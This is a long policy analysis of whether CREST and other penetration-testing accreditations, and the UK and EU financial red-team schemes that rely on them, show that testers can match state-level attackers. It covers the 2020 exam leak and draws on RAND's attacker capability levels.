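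The section on implants is typical of the approach. A manager has to explain how to make an implant safe, for example by setting a date after which it stops working, making it accept only signed commands, or tying it to one environment so that it won't run elsewhere. These precautions help a team keep control of hostile software running inside a working bank. A state's hackers would want many of the same features for their own reasons, but knowing why they are useful takes much less skill than building them.

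CREST also publishes a reading list, which covers leadership and risk more than hacking. It includes the guides to CBEST and TIBER-EU and a book billed as a non-technical guide to 51 cyber terms for leaders. The certificate is still useful, because a poor manager can cause an outage or let a test become illegal. But it is some evidence about the person in charge, not direct evidence of the testers' skill.

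### What CREST checks about a company

A company must meet CREST's published standard to sell accredited penetration tests. Adam King of the testing firm Sentrium, whose director worked on the standard with CREST, summarises it in *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard*. Sentrium markets its services partly on its CREST membership, so the summary may be more favourable than an outsider's, but its list of requirements is useful.

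There are six areas:

- **Preparation:** confidentiality agreements, contracts, the company's own security controls and briefings with clients before work starts.
- **Scoping:** a written record of what the client needs, agreed ways to communicate and transfer data, and plans for handling an incident.
- **Execution:** a defined method, secure handling of client information and clear procedures for exploiting weaknesses.
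- **Reporting:** quality checks and a consistent system for rating how serious a finding is.
- **People:** technical expertise, continued learning and involvement in the wider security community.
- **Tools:** software that is up to date, effective and secure, and a mixture of automated and manual work.

Most of the accreditation requirements concern whether the company is well run. The requirement to mix manual and automated testing is better evidence of skill, because it should exclude companies that only run a scanner and forward the results.

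The area on people contains the two remaining clues to skill. One is technical expertise, for which the obvious evidence is individual certificates, which people earn by passing the exams. The other is community involvement, such as publishing research and developing open-source tools. Published research deserves more attention than it usually gets, since other specialists can judge its quality. However, CREST presents it as a way to support the community, and a firm can presumably meet that criterion by attending events instead.

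In his outline of company accreditation, King doesn't mention any stage at which CREST watches a team attack a live system, or gives the company a test target and compares its results with those of other companies. The NCSC does at least read CHECK companies' reports from real tests.

### The exam leak of 2020

CREST's exams are the main evidence of skill in this system, so it matters whether people can pass them by knowing the questions in advance. In August 2020, documents bearing the name of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member, appeared in two online collections, one on GitHub and one on Dropbox, as the technology news site The Register first reported. The files related to the infrastructure and application versions of the CCT exam, and some were in a folder marked "cheatsheets".

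According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, an account created in July had also posted CREST multiple-choice questions with answers. One file included the line "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time" and advice to speak to a line manager to book it before the exam. On its face, this describes a practice version of the real exam, which the writer thought a manager could arrange.

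Both organisations played the matter down at first. CREST said the content was mostly a member company's internal training material, plus a small amount of old exam material no longer in use. NCC Group said the files were a mix of old training documents and content that was unconnected to the company or wrongly attributed to it. *CREST we are investigating NCC Group certification cheat sheet scandal* (2020), Vumetric's repost of The Register's coverage, quotes an email in which CREST told members that it had retired the leaked elements between June 2018 and July 2020. July 2020 was only weeks before the story broke, so some of the material may have been in use until shortly before then.

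More files then appeared. CREST suspended the two CCT exams for up to a month while it reviewed them, according to Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020). A few days later, CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate, and its chairman, Mark Turner, who was also a director at NCC Group, stepped aside.

The investigation took a year and also involved the NCSC. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) gives the fullest account of the outcome. The investigator reviewed about 400 files and found concerning content in 25, including revision notes, training material and "brain dumps", which are notes that candidates wrote from memory after their exams. He also interviewed 22 people in confidence, examined NCC Group's policies and ordered a detailed review of its training material.

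CREST published its conclusions on 26 August 2021. It found that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and the confidentiality agreements that candidates sign. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and somebody else had made notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer of the people involved. The breaches did not reach CREST's threshold for expelling a member, so it imposed new security and process requirements on the company. Nobody has established who posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

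NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and said it had already improved its processes. It stressed the findings that the activities had stopped by 2014 and that there was no evidence that the company had known about or condoned them, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

The investigator found no evidence that anyone had benefited, but would probably have found none even if a few candidates had. They had sat the exams at least six years earlier. Pass rates might reveal cheating on a large scale, but a few people who had seen the questions would hardly affect them, and few people will tell an investigator that they cheated. The note about passing first time shows at least that its author expected the material to help.

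CREST never published the investigator's report, which would have let outsiders judge this better. In May 2021 it said the report contained information given in confidence and had to stay confidential under its complaints process. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), another repost from The Register, describes an angry reaction, with several people in the industry worried that CREST was quietly burying the scandal. That August, CREST released its own statement and summary instead.

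The most mocking response came from the Pwnie Awards, annual prizes for the best and worst in security, which nominated CREST and NCC Group for "Most Epic Fail". Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021) complains that CREST asked people to send evidence to a Gmail address and announced its decision not to publish by quietly changing its website. It was reasonable to promise confidentiality to witnesses who might be accusing their own employer, but CREST could presumably have released a version without names and identifying details and still kept that promise.

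There was also a question about the impartiality of the people who judged the case. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, told Muncaster that the investigator had no earlier connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry, and that every member pays the same fee, so a large company has no financial hold over CREST. But the people who considered the investigator's report and made recommendations were NCC Group's peers, elected to CREST's executive by the member companies. They compete with NCC Group, which might make them harsh, but they also sell services on the strength of the same certificates and shared an interest in the exams' reputation.

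Glover called the response "entirely proportionate". Brian Honan, founder of BH Consulting, argued that the industry lacks any strong way to hold individuals, companies or certification bodies to account, and compared it with professions that can stop people from practising. SANS, which sells certifications itself, suggested that outside boards accredit and regularly audit the bodies that issue them.

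The leak is very little evidence about any certificate in use today. Certificates from 2012 to 2014 had expired by 2017 unless their holders renewed them, and CREST has since replaced the exams. The more lasting lesson is that people can eventually rehearse any exam that changes slowly. Testing companies have an incentive to help their staff pass, because they need certified staff to win work. They also train those staff themselves, and their employees sit the same exams year after year and talk to each other.

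### How the exams changed afterwards

CREST promised clearer guidance on acceptable training, and member companies must now make declarations about their training material as part of accreditation. It also agreed to rewrite its confidentiality agreements, according to Vumetric's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam-cheating scandal* (2021).

The exams changed much more, though CREST gives different reasons. In a presentation to candidates, CREST (2024) traced the overhaul to 2020, when the pandemic began and people were asking for more modern exams. It moved its exams to the test centres of Pearson VUE, which runs professional exams worldwide, with the CRT moving in 2023 and the CCT in 2024.

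The old CCT practical took place in hotels in a few locations, and candidates brought their own laptops. They spent two and a half hours on a scenario and three and a half hours on hands-on testing, after sitting a three-hour written exam on an earlier day. Candidates can now take a three-hour written paper and a three-hour practical on the same day. Total exam time has fallen from nine hours to six, and hands-on time from three and a half hours to three. CREST says the new exam tests a wider set of skills, including cloud systems, macOS and containers (packages that let software run in isolation). Covering more topics in less time must mean less depth somewhere, even if the old exam had time to spare.

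Supplied machines probably make it harder for candidates to take exam material away. Under the old rules for the specialist exam, candidates had to remove their laptop's hard disk and hand it over for wiping. Now they never connect their own equipment. But they have to work on an unfamiliar machine, and although they can upload scripts and tools, CREST doesn't guarantee that these will run.

CREST can create labs on demand and change their content with much less effort, which should also help against leaks. But many more people now see the exams, and any of them could write down the questions. According to a case study by AWS, whose cloud hosts the labs, practical exams expanded from 3 countries to more than 80, and from a handful of centres that ran them monthly to over 1,000 that run them daily. CREST says it regularly searches the web for leaked material and asks candidates to report anything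 suspicious.

Candidates have had mixed reactions to the exams. One who had taken CREST exams since 2014 complained of poor equipment at the test centres, and said someone had to scroll up and down to see the testing machine's whole screen. Another said approved courses were prohibitively expensive and the only realistic way to practise was to sit the exam repeatedly. If so, a pass on the third attempt partly reflects familiarity with the format, and the certificate doesn't show which attempt succeeded.

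Another candidate asked how a CRT certificate could mean the same thing from year to year while the exam kept changing. CREST replied that it monitors pass rates and candidates' performance to keep its exams consistent, but gave no figures. Publishing the figures would take little effort and would let buyers see how selective each certificate is.

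## How do financial regulators rely on tester accreditation?

A bank that has to run a threat-led penetration test must satisfy its regulator that the testers are good enough. In the UK, it hires a firm from an approved list, and firms qualify for the list partly through CREST's exams. In the EU, it collects certificates, CVs and references from the firm it chooses, and an official checks them against published criteria. The EU bank has to think harder about what a certificate shows, because the EU rules don't name a particular certificate.

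### CBEST and its approved providers

UK regulators have run CBEST since 2014. They usually ask a firm to take part as part of their regular supervision, but a firm can volunteer, and the regulators can also ask for a test after an incident to check that repairs have worked. The firm appoints a small control group of senior people to manage the test in secret. The Bank of England divides the project into four phases and gives an indicative length for each:

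1. **Initiation, about 6 weeks.** The firm and the regulators agree which business services and systems the testers will attack, and the firm hires its providers.
2. **Threat intelligence, about 10 weeks.** An intelligence firm works out who might attack and writes the scenarios. The testers turn these into a draft plan and present it to the regulators.
3. **Penetration testing, about 14 weeks.** The testers carry out the plan on live systems and assess how well the firm detects and responds to attacks.
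4. **Closure, about 4 weeks.** The firm finalises its repair plan, and the providers discuss the test with the regulators.

The Bank warns firms not to treat these figures as a fixed plan. A firm must allow more than 14 weeks for testing if the agreed scope requires it. A CBEST test can therefore run longer than usual against a well-defended target, though the firm pays for the extra time.

Both the intelligence firm and the testing firm need CBEST accreditation. The Bank says it accredits providers itself, but every provider must also be a CREST member with CREST-certified staff. A testing firm needs holders of the Certified Simulated Attack Specialist and Certified Simulated Attack Manager certificates, which CREST has since renamed Red Team Specialist and Red Team Manager. An intelligence firm needs a CREST-certified threat intelligence manager.

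The division of labour between the Bank and CREST is hard to follow. In the same guide, the Bank calls CREST "the CBEST accreditation body" and sends firms to CREST's website for the list of approved companies. It says it has reviewed CREST's process for accrediting companies and added requirements specific to finance. The Bank therefore depends on CREST for both the exams and much of the company assessment.

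The Bank says the manager certificate is designed to show competence in penetration testing, project management and managing risks to live systems, while the specialist certificate shows that the holder is "very experienced in simulated attack techniques". It also says that the regulators have assessed the exams as demonstrating skill, knowledge and competence, and that having people in both roles ensures "the highest standard of testing" in a safe, controlled environment.

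I expect a regulator to defend its own entry requirement, but the exams don't support all of its claims. A six-hour exam can't show that someone is very experienced, especially now that CREST has dropped the prerequisite for the specialist exam. The manager exam has no practical, so it is only indirect evidence of competence at penetration testing. The Bank's 2024 guide uses the exams' old names, so the regulators may have assessed versions that CREST has since replaced.

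Certified people must also sign off all major activities and reports, but as with CHECK team leaders, they may not have done the hardest parts of the test themselves.

The Bank has better evidence of skill than the certificates, if it chooses to use it. Its standard contract clauses require a firm to hand over, on request, every draft and final document that its providers produce, and one stated purpose of these clauses is to assure the quality of the providers. Regulators also meet the providers after each test, so over several years they must see good and bad work from the same companies on similar targets. That would be a much better guide to skill than an exam, but a bank choosing a provider sees only the list.

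The Bank also tries to stop either side from rigging a test. A provider has to tell the regulators if it suspects that a customer has excluded vulnerable systems, warned the security staff, altered the reports or pressed for a good result. The customer has to tell CREST if a provider manipulates the test. A provider that reports its customer may lose future work, so I'd guess the regulators don't hear about the milder cases.

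### STAR-FS gives CREST a larger role

In 2024, UK regulators introduced STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack & Response for the Finance Sector) for firms not large enough to need CBEST. The tests follow the same four phases as CBEST, but the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide*, which the regulators developed with CREST, describes three main differences.

The firm manages the test itself, whereas the regulators lead a CBEST test. The regulators receive a summary and the repair plan, and a firm that disagrees with the findings can add caveats to the reports before the regulators see them. A test that a firm starts itself can still count towards the firm's supervision, provided the regulators know about it, can comment on the scope and get the repair plan at the end.

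CREST accredits the providers through a process that the regulators have reviewed and agreed. The required certificates are the same as for CBEST, but the certified people must also show experience in financial services. This is sensible because someone who has never seen a bank's payment systems may not know which of them matter.

The assessments of the firm's threat intelligence and of its ability to detect and respond to attacks are optional, but they form part of every CBEST test.

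CREST therefore sets the exams, approves the companies, helped to write the guide and handles complaints about providers. This is efficient, and the regulators probably couldn't spare the staff to do all this work themselves for hundreds of smaller firms. But CREST collects fees from its members, and under STAR-FS the regulators see less of the work that might reveal a weak member.

### DORA and TIBER-EU name no certificate

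The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires threat-led penetration tests of the financial firms whose failure would do the most damage, including systemically important banks, the largest payment companies and the central counterparties that guarantee trades between other firms. An authority can excuse a firm if a test isn't justified.

DORA, published in the Official Journal on 27 December 2022, contains few rules on testers' credentials. Article 27 requires testers to be of the highest suitability and reputation, and to have specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-team testing. They must also either be "certified by an accreditation body in a Member State" or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, so certification is optional. Testers also need an independent assurance or audit report, but it covers how well they manage the risks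 of testing and protect the customer's information, so it is weak evidence of how well they attack.

The detailed criteria are in Article 7 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which the Commission based on TIBER-EU. Before each test, the firm's control team has to ensure that the external testers:

- provide detailed CVs, and copies of certificates that are appropriate "according to recognised market standards"
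- provide at least five references from previous assignments
- assign a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-team testing, and at least two more testers with at least two years each
- have taken part, as a team, in at least five previous assignments
- have a broad range of skills, including exploit development, social engineering, physical break-ins and knowledge of the customer's business
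- have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence

Threat-intelligence firms face similar rules but need only three references and a team of two. DORA also lets financial firms use their own staff as testers for some tests, as long as they hire external testers for at least every third test. Under CBEST, the testers always come from an independent company.

These minimums are quite low. A team of three could qualify with nine years' combined experience, and one person could account for all five assignments. The Commission counts assignments "related to penetration testing and red team testing", which seems to allow ordinary penetration tests, and a junior tester might do five of those in a few months. The preamble warns that firms should choose testers who can run intelligence-led red-team tests, "and not only penetration tests", but a control team that only checks the numbers could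 fail to notice that a team has only done penetration tests.

The EU criteria still have one clear advantage over an exam, because references and past assignments concern work on real networks. A bank can phone a previous customer and ask whether the testers got in, how they did it and whether anyone noticed them. The customer may not want to discuss a secret test in much detail, but the bank can still learn something from a guarded answer that it couldn't learn from an exam certificate.

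### What happens when no qualified team is available

The Commission allows firms to hire testers who don't meet the criteria "in exceptional circumstances". The firm must take measures to reduce the resulting risks and record them. In the preamble, the Commission says this is meant for firms that can show no suitable provider is available, and that it expects the authority to assess the case.

Under this exception, a bank that can't find an experienced team may use a less experienced one. The exception covers the rules on certificates, references, insurance, experience, skills and conflicts of interest. The team must still remove malware and delete stolen passwords after the test, and it may not destroy equipment without permission, deliberately interrupt critical services or attack systems outside the scope.

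Under TIBER-EU, the firm must first discuss the matter with the test manager, an official from the authority that oversees the test. According to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), the firm must not sign the contract if the test manager decides that the chosen testers do not meet the applicable standards. The test manager does not recommend providers, so the firm has to find a replacement itself.

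### Why the ECB dropped its list of certificates

The European Central Bank's 2018 procurement guidelines for TIBER-EU included a list of certificates, but its 2025 guidance does not. The ECB explains that the available red-team certificates vary between markets, and that new ones appear while old ones disappear. For example, both CREST certificates that the Bank of England named in 2024 now have different names.

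The ECB tells firms how to judge a certificate for themselves. They should find out:

- what education or experience a candidate needs before taking the exam
- whether the issuing body is well established and has a good reputation
- whether candidates answer multiple-choice questions or carry out attacks in a lab
- whether the certificate expires, and whether an older one had the same requirements
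- whether anyone supervises the exam, and whether the questions and answers are online

This is the most useful advice on certificates in the regulators' documents. A bank that applied it to CREST's specialist exam would give the exam credit for its supervision, practical component and three-year limit, but mark it down for requiring no prior experience. The ECB also tells firms not to rely on certificates alone, and to talk to the testers to find out what they know.

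The ECB does list the subjects that the team's certificates should test rigorously, including exploit development, writing custom malware, attacks on Windows domains, physical security and getting past several kinds of security software. The practical part of CREST's specialist exam covers only some of these, so a team with no other certificates would probably fall short of the ECB's guidance.

The team can also bring in outside specialists, such as a programmer, once the test manager and the control team lead have discussed it. The specialists only have to pass a background check, which seems a sensible way to involve an expert exploit writer who has never managed a client or sat an exam. Such a person may contribute more to a difficult attack than anyone else, but won't count towards the team's formal qualifications.

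### How the two approaches treat the same team

| | CBEST | STAR-FS | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the testers | Bank of England, with CREST membership | CREST | The tested firm, with an official able to object |
| Named certificates | CREST's specialist and manager certificates | The same | None |
| Required experience | The Bank infers it from the certificates | Financial services experience, in addition to the certificates | Five years for the manager, two years for each of two testers |
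| References | The firm can ask for them | The firm can ask for them | At least five |
| If no qualified team is available | The test waits for an accredited provider | The test waits for an accredited provider | The firm may use the exception |

Suppose four testers who all hold CREST certificates and have run dozens of red-team tests leave a large consultancy to start their own company. They can't do CBEST work until the new company has joined CREST and obtained accreditation. Their years of experience would count immediately in the EU, but the ECB asks for the five references at company level, and a new company may struggle to provide them.

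A Dutch company might have attacked banks successfully in red-team tests for ten years, with staff who hold only OffSec certificates. It could meet all of the EU criteria, but with the same skills it couldn't take part in CBEST in the UK without joining CREST and putting some of its staff through CREST's exams.

An international bank may want a single test to satisfy both British and European regulators. The Bank of England will recognise a joint test only if it meets CBEST's minimum criteria, and the ECB also asks for its own criteria to be met. The bank would therefore need a provider with both the British accreditation and the European references. Combining an exam with a record of real work might produce a better team than either set of rules would alone, but it leaves the bank with fewer companies to choose from.

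### Protection from damage, and claims of skill

Regulators mostly justify these requirements as a way to protect live systems, as the Bank of England does for CBEST. The Bank's STAR-FS guide describes even the CREST certificates, whose exams require people to break into computers, as "another measure" to reduce the risk to live systems.

The European Commission says that testers need the highest level of skill, both to provide an effective service and to reduce the risks of testing.

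Safety and skill overlap. An inexperienced tester may crash a payment server by running an exploit they don't understand, so a regulator that wants to avoid outages will exclude some bad testers. But testers who write their own exploits take more risks, because nobody else has used that code on a working system, so a regulator that worries mainly about damage has some reason to discourage them.

The regulators also claim that their testers are skilled. The Bank of England says so directly about the certificates, and the Commission distinguishes red-team skills from those of ordinary penetration testing. The European Central Bank sets the most ambitious goal, which is for red teams to aspire to tests in which they can "mimic a nation state actor" and to match the defences they face. But this goal appears in guidance on choosing a provider, and the minimum requirements in the same document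 are much lower, so a team whose testers each have two years' experience meets them.

CREST, which sells the exams, makes the strongest claims about accredited testers. Its *CBEST* page says that they need to demonstrate "extremely high levels of technical knowledge, skill and competency". CREST also promises there that testers can do technically difficult work while ensuring "that no damage or risk is caused". No tester can guarantee that on a live system, and regulators acknowledge this by asking firms to plan for disruption and letting them stop a test at any time.

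Testing companies also treat the accreditation as proof of quality. *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks*, in the trade publication RegTech Analyst, quotes Phil Robinson of Prism Infosec calling it a "world-class accreditation". It may be hard to get, but a bank would still have to find out for itself how well the company's testers perform.

### What CBEST tests have found

The regulators publish a summary of CBEST findings from time to time, without naming the firms. The latest, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), covers 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructure. The testers found weaknesses in five areas:

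- **Systems and data.** Some firms had unpatched or badly configured machines, or didn't encrypt stored data well enough.
- **Identity and access.** Testers exploited weak passwords, passwords stored as plain text and accounts with more privileges than they needed.
- **Detection and response.** Some firms had poorly tuned monitoring, so they were slower to notice an attack or failed to spot data leaving the network.
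- **Network security.** Some firms didn't separate critical systems from the rest of the network, or development systems from live ones.
- **Staff.** People fell for phishing emails and kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

The summary counts 469 successful "tactics" across the 13 tests, or about 36 per test. The regulators don't say how many attempts failed, how many tests ended with the testers in control of a critical system, or whether the firms gave the testers any help. Malicious insiders were among the attackers that testers most often imitated, and a tester playing an insider starts with access that an outsider would have to gain. The figure shows that accredited testers regularly make progress inside large financial firms, but it can't be turned into a success rate.

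The testers' methods matter more for judging their skill. The attackers they most often imitated included highly capable state actors, which the regulators describe as using unpublished flaws, custom malware and AI-driven automation. But according to the summary, testers commonly used much more ordinary methods. They sent targeted phishing emails or came in through suppliers, found passwords on shared drives, loaded malicious code through trusted programs and moved around with standard remote-access tools. The regulators say their list isn't exhaustive, so some teams may have used more advanced techniques.

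Ordinary methods are often the right choice, because a state's hackers would also use a password found in a spreadsheet. The NCSC's contribution to the summary similarly describes how Volt Typhoon, a highly capable group that has targeted critical infrastructure in the US, relies on valid accounts and on tools already present in its victims' networks. A tester who gets in by such methods has imitated part of what a state does.

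But the results can't show what the testers would have done if the passwords had been safe. This hardly matters for most financial firms, because unsafe passwords are their urgent problem. It matters a great deal for an organisation that has fixed the basics and wants to know whether it could resist an attack by a state. CBEST's published record contains little evidence about how accredited testers perform against that kind of target.

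These problems have lasted for years. In the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), the regulators wrote that the findings "again" showed the importance of basic cyber hygiene. This may be because firms are slow to fix what testers find, or because different firms make the same mistakes. The 2025 summary also gives a reason to be wary of firms' self-assessments, since firms scored themselves above their own targets in all four areas of CREST's tool for measuring how well an organisation handles threat intelligence.

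### Whether there are enough good providers

Regulators rarely criticise providers in public. The Bank of England says accredited providers bring a high level of technical expertise and a deep understanding of the financial sector, but it gives no figures to support this and doesn't compare providers.

The regulators "strongly encourage" firms to use a different provider from the one in their previous CBEST test, and they plan to look more closely at firms that don't and ask them why. They argue that the sector shouldn't depend too heavily on one provider and that different providers use different methods and techniques. The ECB also recommends a new provider for every test, because it may bring a fresh outlook and a different approach.

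The regulators evidently expect a second accredited team to find weaknesses that the first one missed, since otherwise a firm would gain little by changing providers. The teams may have different specialisms, or a team that knows a network may repeat what worked last time. Some teams may also be better than others, though the regulators don't say so. Whatever the reason, a firm that has been through one accredited test without serious findings should not assume that another accredited team would find nothing serious either.

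It's hard to tell how scarce good providers are. The Bank of England tells firms that a project's length depends partly on provider availability. The European Commission thought a shortage likely enough to write an exception for it. The European Central Bank recommends using a code name for the customer during procurement, because the security community is small enough that a tester may know someone on the defending team.

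The ECB also says that the market for these services "varies widely", and warns that small teams can run short of people during holidays or when someone leaves. A test that takes several months may depend on one or two key people, so a firm has to be told about any change in the team and agree to it. The ECB seems more worried here about losing particular people than about losing a certificate, and I think that is right, because a replacement with the same certificate may be much less able.

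### Accreditation outside Britain and the EU

CREST says on its financial services page that some national and regional supervisors have adopted its standards, rely on its accreditations and "demand CREST qualified professionals" for high-risk work. It doesn't name these supervisors there or say which certificates they require. The ECB advises international firms to compare the rules before they plan a test, because some regulators may require recognised accreditation or certification where the EU does not.

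More supervisors may soon follow the British model. *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services* (Healy, 2026) describes a general framework that CREST released in June 2026 for financial firms and for supervisors developing their own schemes. Like CBEST, the framework has four phases and starts from a firm's important business services. It requires at least two attack scenarios, one fewer than TIBER-EU.

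The framework also includes CREST-accredited providers and "appropriately certified individuals", again to reduce risk on live systems. A supervisor with few specialists could save a lot of work by adopting it, but its approval of testers would then depend on exams and company checks run by the organisation that wrote the framework. The supervisor also might not have the Bank of England's ten years of test reports to compare those exams and checks with.

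## Can a certificate tell a state-grade team from a competent commercial one?

The CBEST results don't show how accredited testers would do against a company that has fixed its basic problems and now worries about a foreign intelligence agency. To find out, a buyer needs a description of a state's hackers specific enough to compare with an exam syllabus. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) contains one, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

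### What a state can put into an attack

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and other resources behind them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
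| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, plus access that the state has built up over decades |

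OC3 also covers insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have little money or hacking experience but already have access. The figures describe the top of each level, so many OC4 operations will be smaller than the table suggests. RAND estimates that the strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those states care about most.

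*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, uses the same scale and definitions. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the top organisations in similar terms, with more than 1,000 staff, including hackers, saboteurs, surveillance experts, logistics specialists and spies.

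The EU's rules for threat-led tests normally require at least a manager and two testers, and TIBER-EU requires at least 12 weeks of active testing. If all three work full time, that is 36 person-weeks. An OC3 group of ten people working for four months puts in about 170, roughly five times as much. An OC4 operation at full size takes 5,200 person-weeks. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people would take 52,000 in a single year, more than 1,400 times the EU minimum. RAND describes OC5 operations as lasting "years", so the largest would take even more.

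Head counts overstate the difference in some ways. A test team doesn't have to hide who it works for, and it can ask the customer for documents that a spy would spend months trying to steal. And many of the 1,000 people will be doing jobs that no penetration test needs.

In another way, the figures understate a state team's resources. An OC4 budget of $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 each for the year, which would barely cover salaries. It leaves almost nothing for tools, servers and the stock of software flaws, because the state paid for those earlier and can reuse them. RAND makes the same point. A web browser flaw might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has it can use it against one more target for very little.

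Much of what makes a state dangerous therefore comes from its organisation, which an individual's certificate doesn't measure. If a senior operator from an intelligence agency passed a CREST exam, the certificate would show only what that operator could do alone, in a few hours, with CREST's equipment.

### Where accredited testers appear in RAND's security levels

RAND also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for the organisations under attack, each meant to withstand attackers in the category with the same number. An SL2 system, for example, should withstand most OC2 attacks. For each level, RAND lists the measures an organisation would probably need at a minimum, and from SL2 upwards these include outside testing or red-teaming.

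At SL2, RAND wants an "accredited third-party organization" to review and penetration test the system before anyone considers it secure. It mentions accreditation for testers at no other level.

At SL3, where the attackers are crime syndicates and insiders, RAND asks for an "elite external team" that can simulate the relevant attacker. Such a team would usually include people who have worked in places like Google's Project Zero, a group that hunts for unpublished flaws in widely used software. It should understand operating system internals and the methods of advanced attackers, and have a proven record of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The organisation should pay the team well, show it the system's design and code, and give it an employee's login to test what an insider could do.

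At SL4, the testers also need a proven track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. At SL5, RAND adds a proactive search for crucial vulnerabilities, including unpublished ones.

On this reading, accreditation is suitable evidence about testers when the attacker they imitate is one professional with a few weeks and $10,000. The levels build on each other, so an SL4 organisation still needs its accredited test. But before RAND trusts a team to imitate a stronger attacker, it wants a different kind of evidence, all of it about what the team's members have done in their careers.

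RAND's lists are based on the judgement of its researchers and the people they interviewed, who didn't measure any testers' skill. RAND doesn't say which accreditation it has in mind or how a buyer should check that a team is elite. It also warns that its lists are not a standard for organisations to comply with.

Most of RAND's security level definitions describe a system that can "likely" thwart most attackers of a certain kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND describes these attackers in numbers but never says what probability "likely" stands for. Without that probability, nobody can say how many failed attacks, by how good a team, would be enough to show that a system has reached SL3.

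### A state's abilities beside the exams

RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 attack methods, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security. A method succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the model weights, and an attacker would normally need to combine several methods.

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
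|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a single unpublished flaw | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of unpublished flaws | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Wiretaps and eavesdropping | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
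| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed a good deal about the less familiar methods, but the pattern is still useful for designing an exam. Criminals and states are about equally good at tricking employees, so a phishing exam can't distinguish them. They differ most in the last four rows, so an exam meant to identify a state-grade team would have to test abilities like those.

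Nine of the 38 methods have the lowest score for OC3 and a higher one for a state, although RAND's text counts only eight. They include putting pressure on a company through its investors or other organisations, reading data from the signals that hardware leaks, and armed break-ins. None of the nine is among the hands-on tasks in CREST's red team specialist exam.

The next table sets a state unit's main abilities beside what the accreditation schemes examine.

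| What a state unit can do | What exams and company standards examine |
|---|---|
| Find new vulnerabilities | CREST's syllabus stresses flaws with public exploit code. CHECK requires tests for obvious vulnerabilities. |
| Write its own tools | CREST supplies the tools and examines implant design in writing only. CHECK companies must explain their tools to the customer. |
| Stay hidden for months or years | Specialist candidates get a detection score over three hours. |
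| Recruit or plant insiders | Specialist candidates practise attacks that start from an insider's position. No exam covers real recruitment. |
| Use legal powers and intercept communications | Nothing. Candidates have to know the law and stay within it. |

The last two rows matter less than they might seem to. Testers can't bribe an engineer or tap a telephone exchange, but the customer can give them a leg-up by handing over whatever a bribe would have bought, such as a login or a network diagram. RAND recommends leg-ups at SL3, and they work much the same way for any team that knows how to use the access.

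The first three rows describe skills that a tester either has or lacks, and the exams sample only the easier part of each. Finding new vulnerabilities is one of these skills. Many specialists examine OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, yet RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in it over nine years. Those flaws existed before anyone reported them, and RAND says that many attackers find flaws years before they become public. A team that knows only published flaws can confirm that the customer has installed its updates, but can't say much about an attacker who uses flaws that no update fixes yet.

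An examiner could not reasonably ask candidates to find a new flaw in OpenSSL during a three-hour exam. An examiner could test a milder version of the same skill by asking them to find an unfamiliar flaw in a small program written for the exam, but they would need much longer than three hours to do it properly.

Custom tools are similar. Defensive software is best at recognising familiar tools, and Cobalt Strike is very familiar because criminals use it as well as red teams. Candidates for CREST's specialist exam can use it, and they also have Visual Studio, a program for writing software, to build the small files that deliver an attack. This shows that they can adapt a public tool, which is the skill most red teams need from week to week.

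CREST expects candidates to slow down their network traffic, limit the log entries they cause and evade "common enterprise monitoring solutions". A very well-defended company may have uncommon, undocumented monitoring and people who study its alerts. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

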